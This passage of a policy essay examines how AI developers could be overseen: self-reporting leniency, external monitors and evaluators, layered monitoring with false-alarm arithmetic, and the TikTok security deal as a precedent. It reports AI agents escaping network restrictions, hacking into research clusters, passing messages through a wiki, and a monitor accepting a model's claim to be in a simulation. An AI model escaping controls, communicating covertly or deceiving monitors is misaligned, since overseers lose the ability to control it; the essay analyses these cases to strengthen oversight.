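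On these numbers, the discount has to be more than 80 percent, and it would have to be larger if the regulator detected a smaller share of the sessions. Halving the penalty for self-reported sessions, as suggested earlier for the provider's deposit, would be enough only if outsiders could find at least half of the sessions.

Leniency for self-reporting has to cover the restriction as well as the fine. In the Harrington example, a provider would gain little by reporting itself if it avoided the $40,000 fine but still faced a restriction costing $160,000. The regulator should cut off the agent's internet access if that is necessary to prevent harm, but it can restore access as soon as the correction works instead of extending the cutoff by months as punishment.

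If companies pay a smaller penalty when they report their own breaches, there is a real risk that they will treat the discount as permission to breach. The regulator should still make companies that report themselves compensate victims and give up whatever they gained. It should also withhold the discount from any company that hasn't searched its logs regularly.

Aviation offers a precedent for limiting leniency to occasional offenders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply if the FAA has found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years.

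A strict five-year rule would work badly for the coding agent. With ten stray sessions a month, the provider would use up its only waiver almost immediately and then have a strong incentive to stay silent. A better rule would keep the discount for every report made promptly but raise the underlying penalty when the same fault returns after the provider claimed to have fixed it.

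## External monitors: who appoints them, what they see and whom they report to

A penalty deters a company only if somebody is likely to notice the next breach. A regulator that can't watch a provider every day can require it to accept an external monitor. Rosen (2019), in *What is a Post-Resolution Monitorship?*, describes the usual American arrangement, in which an agency and a company settle a case and agree that an independent third party will check whether the company keeps to the settlement. Rosen, who works for a firm that sells this service, notes that state attorneys general and licensing boards use monitors, as do federal prosecutors.

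AI companies have invited monitors they chose themselves. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, and Anthropic has brought in METR and the consulting firm Accenture. The companies made these arrangements after breaches, but no authority ordered them to. A company that locks out a monitor required by a settlement breaks the settlement and risks prosecution, whereas OpenAI would face bad publicity and perhaps a contract dispute if it locked out Apollo Research.

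Meta has an imposed monitor under the $17 billion settlement it agreed to with US states in August 2026, which requires it to make Instagram and Facebook less addictive to minors. An independent auditor and a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general will decide whether Meta honours the terms (Swift, 2026, *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*). Most monitors have less authority and only report and recommend. New Mexico won a court order against Meta earlier in August but did not get comparable means of enforcement.

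An authority can also appoint a monitor before anyone has proved a breach. Rosen's example is the merger of AT&T and DirecTV, where a monitor checked whether the companies met the merger's conditions although nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. Similarly, the European Commission can have independent experts evaluate a model that may turn out to comply.

CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the companies that signed the White House Accord and announced that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then, the companies are also to announce how they will keep their models from entering systems in unexpected ways. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor may start work up to a month before those standards exist. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Directors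 are part of the company they oversee, so this review cannot replace the external audit.

### Appointment

In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, picked the firm of his former boss, John Ashcroft, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. After complaints about favouritism, the Justice Department stopped letting prosecutors choose monitors alone. Now the company typically nominates three candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them, a committee reviews the choice and a senior official must approve it, so the company can't install somebody the department distrusts.

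The department's Criminal Division revised its guidance in May 2025 and made monitors harder to justify. Prosecutors must weigh the risk that the company will repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests, whether another authority already oversees it, how good its compliance programme is, and how well it can test its own controls. The expected benefit of a monitor has to outweigh the cost. In the coding-agent example, a provider that never tested its address filter would be a strong candidate for a monitor. A bank that loosened its list might not be, because bank examiners already visit it.

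In the EU, the European Commission chooses the expert. It can advertise for applicants, draw on a standing list or directly appoint a member of the AI Act's scientific panel. Under its procedural regulation, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also check for contracts with the provider under evaluation or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Excluding everyone with one could leave too few candidates, because few organisations can do this work and most have dealt with the companies. METR, for example, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

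OpenAI and Anthropic selected their own evaluators. On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers wanted evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings.

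Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. If an Accenture evaluator wrote a report that delayed a new Claude model, Accenture's own sales could fall.

METR looks more independent because it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI, but he also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI, which had considered paying over $5 billion.

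### Scope

A US corporate monitor deals with the misconduct behind the settlement and the controls meant to prevent it. Under the 2025 guidance, prosecutors should tailor the assignment closely, which saves money but can leave out a related fault. For the coding agent, a mandate to check "connections to unlisted addresses" would cover the filter and the logs. The mandate should also cover any update that could weaken the filter. Otherwise, the monitor might check the March version but have no authority over the June one.

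OpenAI has given each of its assessors a separate subject:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI decides which employees its team of six may interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | The first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest |
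| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. Over four months it will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Each claim could be false, so Apollo can reach a conclusion OpenAI would dislike. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

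Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the Hugging Face case, staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Assessors who study a model's training could miss a decision like that, however good their work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader job, in which embedded evaluators can also verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. However, the tasks announced for Accenture are testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment.

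### Access

American settlements usually give a monitor access to the company's staff, premises and documents, except for confidential legal advice. The EU regulation gives the Commission similarly broad access to AI models. The Commission can ask for more than the employee-level access described earlier if an evaluation requires it, and the provider may not impose technical constraints that hinder a proper evaluation.

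Under an agreement with Anthropic, six staff from the AI evaluator METR have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

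OpenAI's assessors have less access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that in many cases it approves individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

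In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Internal messages serve a similar purpose. Messages from the night of an alert might show why the staff on call dismissed it, which a saved copy of the model can't show.

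OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its training methods and its customers' data, but it could do so by excluding specific kinds of information, as Anthropic does, without deciding in advance whom an assessor may meet.

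An evaluator with full access still needs time to use it. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood as saying that the AI agents used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts often missed key details, or were wrong or overconfident. Six people at Anthropic will presumably have to delegate a lot of reading to AI agents too, so they should check samples of the agents' work by hand.

### Payment

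In the US, a company under a corporate monitor pays the monitor's fees. It can't stop paying without breaking its settlement, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. A bigger worry has been that monitors keep expanding their own work. The 2025 guidance therefore requires a cap on hourly rates, an approved budget, and meetings between the company, the monitor and the prosecutors at least twice a year. But a tight budget can stop a monitor from following up something unexpected, so the prosecutors should be able to approve more spending when the monitor gives a good reason.

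Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly because, it says, the work is urgent. It thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but a reputation for harsh reports could put off any of them.

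METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though it does accept access to models and free use of them. An evaluator in this position still needs the company's permission to do its job. Unless a law or a settlement guarantees access, it may hesitate to publish something that would stop the company from inviting it back.

### Reports

Corporate monitors report to the company and the prosecutors, and the public rarely sees what they write. In 2012 the bank HSBC settled charges over money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to a monitor. A customer later asked for the monitor's report, and a judge ordered the release of a redacted version, but an appeal court reversed that order in 2017. Secrecy can help because employees speak more freely and criminals don't learn the bank's weak points, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the monitor's work.

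Outside evaluators of AI companies can often publish their findings, but no authority has to act on them. METR may publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

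Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

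These terms improve on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. But the terms are still poorly suited to enforcement, because a court deciding whether OpenAI broke an order needs the evidence itself, which the public version may lack. An EU expert, by contrast, can give the Commission the full evidence in confidence. For a breach like the coding agent's, the monitor should send the regulator a complete report and publish a summary that includes what the monitor couldn't check.

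### Disputes and dismissal

A US monitor recommends changes, and the company must adopt them or object within a fixed period and propose an alternative. If they can't agree, prosecutors consider both positions when deciding whether the company has kept to the settlement. The company can't dismiss the monitor by itself, and the Justice Department must approve any replacement. The company also promises not to hire the monitor for some time afterwards, because a monitor hoping for a well-paid job there could soften the reports.

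In the EU, a provider can object, with reasons, to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent. The Commission may end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the provider's objections prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert never met the criteria. A wrong or inconvenient finding is not in itself grounds for removal, so the provider has to contest it in its reply to the Commission.

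OpenAI hardly needs a right of dismissal, because its agreements are so short. It has told Transluce that it intends to follow the six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027. The second assessment would be more valuable because it would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. OpenAI will probably have the results of the first by the time the two sides settle the terms of the second. Transluce may be entirely willing to criticise OpenAI anyway, but a longer contract from the start would have removed any doubt about that.

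A company can also weaken a monitor by discouraging staff from talking to it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property.

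OpenAI rejects this account. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts could both be partly true if the researchers told METR things they thought were part of their job and OpenAI thought were confidential.

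Wang warned that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to work closely with outside safety groups. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, although all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

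An order that imposes a monitor can reduce the risk of such disputes. It can list what employees may tell the monitor, protect them when they stay within that list, and require the company to notify the authority before it dismisses anyone who has dealt with the monitor. The authority could then review the evidence in confidence, which nobody outside OpenAI has been able to demand in this case.

### Do monitors reduce repeat offences?

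In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Justice Department did not measure whether its settlements with companies were reducing crime. Simple comparisons of companies with and without monitors are misleading, because prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least. Suppose 20 percent of monitored companies offend again, compared with 15 percent of the rest. If 30 percent of the monitored companies would have reoffended without monitors, monitoring cut reoffending by a third, even though the raw figures make it look harmful. Monitors also uncover offences that would have stayed hidden, which raises the recorded rate further.

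Individual cases can be read in more than one way. The telecoms company Ericsson accepted a monitor in 2019 when it settled bribery charges for about $1 billion. The Justice Department later found that Ericsson had broken the settlement by withholding information, and in 2023 the company pleaded guilty and paid another $206 million. The monitor did not prevent the breach, but the department discovered it and extended the monitorship by a year.

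Under Facebook's first FTC order, the company paid the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. PwC concluded in 2017 that the programme was working effectively, although Facebook had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. An assessor that relies largely on what the company chooses to describe can miss the problems the order is meant to prevent.

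The best evidence on how to appoint and pay a monitor comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

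The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's alignment. The experiment is still good evidence that auditors can become far more honest when the company they audit no longer controls their appointment and fee. The White House Accord currently leaves both to the company.

### Private verifiers or public supervisors?

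Under most proposals for permanent oversight in the United States, a government would license private organisations, often called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. In Dean Ball's voluntary version, a developer that obtains certification gains protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with the model. If the bank misused the coding agent, for example, a certified provider would be better protected from lawsuits by the website owners.

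In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a non-profit that drafts model legislation, argues that governments can't keep up with AI and that companies can't be trusted to grade themselves. It therefore proposes that the government set safety outcomes and that competing private bodies use their own methods to test whether an AI model achieves them. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks.

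LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five such verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) objects that the developer would typically select and pay its verifier under these plans. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from the coding agent's provider and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, submitting that report costs the verifier $4 million on average. The government could threaten to revoke the verifier's licence for keeping quiet, but if it has only a 10 percent chance of finding out, the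 licence must be worth at least $40 million to the verifier for the threat to work.

Supporters of private verification propose to control this conflict through licensing. Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would supervise the verifiers and could take away their licences. Fathom, which also supports private verification, criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would retain their own auditor without government licensing or rules on conflicts of interest. Both sides accept that the conflict exists, but they disagree about whether licensing is enough to control it. On the numbers above, licensing works only if the government rechecks a substantial share of the verifiers' work, which requires some of the public expertise that the private model was meant to make unnecessary.

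LawAI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a dangerous fault loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. But it loses nothing on harm above the payout cap mentioned earlier. It may also raise the premium instead of demanding a correction, and it has few past claims for estimating the risk. Insurance looks better suited to harms like the damage to website owners, which are frequent enough to price. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a pool would address LawAI's objection more directly.

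Others want public officials to supervise AI companies continuously, as they do banks and nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power stations, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings whenever they choose, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for inspections. The approach is expensive, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and a levy on them could pay for it. The supervisors could work from their own offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do.

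ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines public and private examiners in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet.
2. Once enough accredited verifiers exist, each developer has two examinations for every type of risk, one by the government and one by a verifier it chooses.
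3. The developer still chooses one verifier, but the government assigns the other and continues to do a share of the examinations itself.

When two verifiers examine the same risk, each can expose the other's mistakes, and a developer's preferred verifier would look bad if the assigned one kept finding more problems. ARI would have private verifiers check only whether a developer follows its published safety framework. They could not decide whether the framework is good enough, and only the government could impose penalties.

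Advocates of private verification reply that governments will struggle to hire people who understand the models, because AI companies pay much more. ARI proposes special hiring and pay rules, and expects the government to run short of capacity before competence. That expectation may be optimistic, since few of the AI Office's staff worked on safety when the EU's powers took effect.

Close contact can also lead to capture, where supervisors start to see things the company's way or hope to work there later. Moving supervisors between companies every few years helps, but they lose some of what they learned about each one. Supervisors can also find a problem and still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid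 was eating through its reactor lid.

Supporters of continuous supervision can fairly reply that an occasional auditor would have seen even less. But the Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that regulators should face a deadline to act on a monitor's findings. For the coding agent, the monitor could report a stray session to the regulator within 24 hours, and the regulator would then have a week to restrict the agent or publish its reasons for not doing so.

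## Combining several monitors and enforcers in one design

A monitor can miss a breach, and a regulator can fail to act on one that a monitor reports. An authority can guard against both failures by having several parties look for breaches and giving more than one of them the power to stop the system. But extra monitors add little if they all make the same mistakes, and someone has to decide which reports justify stopping it.

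### Looking from different places

Outsiders can watch the coding agent from five places. The chips can record which software they run. The hosting company knows where the machines send traffic. A monitor with access to the model can test its behaviour and read its written reasoning. In the application, the bank can compare what its programmers asked for with what the agent did. Website owners can spot unexpected visits.

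If an agent reaches a forbidden site through an approved address that forwards its traffic, the hosting company's records look normal, but the agent's reasoning may reveal the plan and the site's owner may notice the visit. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers searching the internet found 15,000 edits on a wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI knew about the incident but had declined to disclose it.

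Detecting a breach, judging it and carrying out the sanction are separate jobs. If one party does all three, a provider can dismiss an alarm because stopping the product would cost it money, and an outside authority could switch off a company's system for reasons unrelated to safety. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore recommend caution with tools that both check compliance and enforce it, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

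### What three monitors miss together

If three monitors each miss 30 percent of breaches, and their misses are independent, only 2.7 percent of breaches (0.3³) will escape all three.

That figure is too optimistic if one fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. All three monitors might read the same incomplete log, for example. If 20 percent of each monitor's misses have a cause common to all, the joint miss rate is about

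0.2 × 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.3)³ ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 percent. The common cause accounts for 6 percentage points of this. A fourth monitor would lower the total only to 6.3 percent, and even a hundred monitors couldn't bring it below 6. Halving the common part, from 20 to 10 percent, would bring the three existing monitors down to about 5 percent. An authority that can afford a fourth monitor may therefore do better to give one of the first three its own source of data.

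The Hugging Face intrusion involved a common-cause failure. OpenAI had intended to keep its test agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both barriers failed through the same internal service, which supplied software packages. The agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so any monitor running there would have been at risk too.

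Monitors built on the same AI model may also share blind spots. An Anthropic monitor accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation, and a second monitor reading the same text might have accepted it too.

Comparing what two monitors catch gives a rough estimate of how many breaches both miss. If each finds 70 breaches and 49 of these are the same, they have found 91 between them. The estimated total is 70 × 70 / 49, or 100, so both have missed about nine. This calculation assumes that the monitors detect breaches independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of breach, the true total is higher. Blockchain News reports that in early tests, an OpenAI monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported independently, plus others. That result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about how well the monitor catches breaches that employees can't notice. A regulator could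 learn more by planting harmless test breaches at random and recording which monitors detect each one.

### The burden of false alarms

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise 1,000 false alarms a month across the coding agent's million sessions. If it also misses 30 percent of breaches, it would catch seven of the ten stray sessions, so only 7 of its 1,007 alarms would be real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 84 hours a month reviewing them. With three such monitors, reviewing every alarm would take about 250 hours a month.

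Acting only when two monitors agree gets rid of most false alarms, at the price of more missed breaches:

| Rule for acting | Breaches caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Breaches caught with 20% common causes | False alarms with 20% common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 7 | 1,000 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Any of three monitors | 9.7 | 3,000 | 9.3 | 2,600 |
| At least two of three | 7.8 | 3 | 7.9 | 200 |

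In the earlier example, a 5 percent probability of a breach was enough to justify cutting the agent off from the internet overnight, while withdrawal required 90 percent. An alarm from one monitor has only a 0.7 percent chance of being real, so it justifies a review or a pause of that one session, but not a general cutoff. When two independent monitors both raise an alarm, the chance rises to about 72 percent, which justifies the cutoff but not withdrawal.

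However, if the monitors share 20 percent of their false alarms, which might happen if they both react to a harmless new software library, agreement between two of them means only about a 4 percent chance of a breach, and even the overnight cutoff is no longer justified. Shared causes of error make detection somewhat worse, but they weaken the evidence from a second alarm much more.

### OpenAI's alert of 20 September

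A correct alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Automated checks monitor the models' activity, other AI systems review suspicious cases, and the most serious alerts go to staff. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff can't prove within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they must pause the activity. This rule is sensible because it stops the system when there is doubt.

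On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, relayed in DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the agent received its first answer from outside at 9:50, the monitoring system raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a staff member acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* explains that an automatic mechanism for ending suspicious runs had not worked as expected, so staff stopped the run by hand.

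OpenAI said the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. But California alleges in its complaint that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Detection took 12 minutes, and somebody looked at the alert almost at once, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, as seems likely, staff should have paused it by about 10:32, about two hours before it was stopped, unless they had shown the alert to be false.

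The agent did little with the extra time and failed at its task. In a commercial product, the same delay could be much worse. If an update caused the coding agent to stray in every session, it would do so about 3,500 times in two and a half hours.

OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also added blocks in two separate security mechanisms, either of which should have prevented the escape on its own. These layered blocks would still both fail if staff entered the same faulty list of permitted addresses in each. The Tribune also reports that the expanded monitoring now covers selected deployments outside the company.

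OpenAI runs all these layers itself. California wants to assess what happened but depends on the information the company provides. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

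### Who receives an alert and who may stop the system

An alert must reach someone who has the authority to act on it. The managers who led OpenAI's response in early July didn't know how significant the warning signs from late May were. A company's internal hierarchy can also delay an alert to an outside enforcer, so the monitoring system should alert the company and the enforcer at the same time.

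For the coding agent, the chain could work as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

| Event | Who learns of it | Who acts, and by when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor raises an alarm | The provider's staff on call and the external monitor | The provider clears the alarm with a written reason within 30 minutes | The session ends automatically |
| Two monitors with separate data agree | The regulator as well | The provider cuts internet access for the affected customers within an hour | The hosting company cuts it |
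| The monitors still disagree after a review | The regulator, with each monitor's records | The regulator decides within 72 hours; access stays off until then | Access returns, and the regulator must publish its reasons |
| The regulator confirms a breach | The provider, the bank and the affected website owners | The regulator chooses the sanction, and the company can appeal to a court | The external monitor reports the delay publicly |

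The automatic stop in the first row ends a suspicious session even if an employee hesitates to act. It needs regular drills, since OpenAI didn't find out that its own stop didn't work until it needed it. The hosting company can act as a backstop only if its contract allows the cutoff.

In this design, the provider makes the first decision because it can act fastest, but it doesn't judge its own breach or set its own penalty. Reports from website owners should trigger a review rather than immediately stop the system, because a competitor could send false ones.

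When monitors disagree about whether a breach occurred, the regulator should first check whether the ones that reported nothing could have detected it. Suppose two monitors rely on the provider's logs, which show nothing, and report no breach, while a website owner has a record of the agent's visit. The regulator should not clear the provider by majority vote, because the two monitors add almost nothing to the logs they both read, while the website owner's record is separate evidence. Either the logs are incomplete or someone else imitated the agent, and the regulator can look for signs of each.

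### The arrangement proposed for TikTok

The US government spent two years negotiating a layered design for TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Officials feared that China's government could use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data or influence which videos they watched. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. Axios's *Scoop: How the Oracle-TikTok deal would work* (2020) describes a proposal from that September, which would have let the US software company Oracle review TikTok's code and every update, and given the American business its own board, approved by the government.

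ByteDance then negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. The two sides exchanged at least 23 sets of revisions. The draft agreement of 23 August 2022 ran to 103 pages and divided the work among several parties:

- *A separate subsidiary.* TikTok U.S. Data Security would protect Americans' data and take over the most sensitive functions, including content moderation. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate its directors, CFIUS would review them, and the board would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance.
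- *Oracle.* It would host the American service, control the data going in and out, and review the code. CyberScoop reports that Oracle would also compile the app, which means turning readable source code into the version that phones run, and deliver it to app stores. Otherwise TikTok could have shown inspectors one version and shipped another.
- *Outside inspectors.* A source code inspector, a cybersecurity auditor, a general auditor and a third-party monitor would check the other layers.
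- *The government.* In some circumstances, it could make ByteDance temporarily stop TikTok in the United States.

Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, called the company's proposed national security agreement the most thorough of its kind he had reviewed in 20 years. But the government rejected it, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it.

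A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, in an opinion included in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). According to the opinion, the government objected that some user data would still have gone to China and that ByteDance executives could still have directed the American business. After long technical discussions with Oracle, officials doubted that even a company with its resources could review the code adequately. TikTok replied that standard industry methods would speed up the work, and that the draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first review. But officials also thought that China could exert influence through commercial features that no code review would reveal.

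The two sides disagreed just as much about the power to stop the service. TikTok's witness called it a "unilateral remedy", unmatched in such agreements, that the government could use if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the data rules. The government objected that it couldn't order a stop based on its own assessment of the risk. It also doubted that it could monitor TikTok well enough to notice the violations that would trigger one.

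Most of these objections have the same cause. ByteDance would have kept writing the code, including the video recommendation system, and officials expected the subsidiary's staff to give in to pressure from above. More inspectors would not have changed either fact. The government concluded that the agreement ultimately depended on trusting ByteDance.

This was an untested prediction. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok. Simkins pointed out that CFIUS had previously accepted Chinese takeovers when a trusted American company did the sensitive work, as IBM did after it sold its personal computer business to Lenovo. The judges deferred to the government on national security and didn't decide whether the layers would have worked.

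The replacement plan, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), would give American investors majority ownership of a new joint venture. ByteDance would keep less than 20 percent and choose one of seven directors, and that director could not sit on the security committee. Megerian (2025), in *White House says Oracle would manage TikTok security for U.S. users*, adds that Oracle would oversee a licensed copy of the recommendation system. The deal closed in January 2026.

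Selling most of the business addresses the common cause more directly than adding another auditor would. But the plan made Oracle both the security provider and the independent monitor, so Oracle would be checking its own work. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reports that critics also saw the plan as a repeat of the earlier arrangement, on which Oracle and TikTok had already spent years and billions of dollars.

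An AI regulator could copy the rule that the host installs only code it has reviewed. For the coding agent, this would stop the provider from testing one version of the filter and shipping another. The regulator should also be able to order a short stop on strong suspicion, since a provider could otherwise prevent the stop by hiding the violation. This power should have limits, though. The appeals court warned that involving officials in the daily operation of a communications platform would raise free-speech problems of its own, and the same could be true of a popular chatbot.

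### Six layers for checking large-scale AI

Baker and his co-authors, most of them at the research organisation RAND, ask how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They cover training and deployment that use thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspector would have to check that the computing work a country declares is what it claims to be, and that no large amount of work goes undeclared. They propose six layers:

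| Layer | How it works | Use in commercial enforcement |
|---|---|---|
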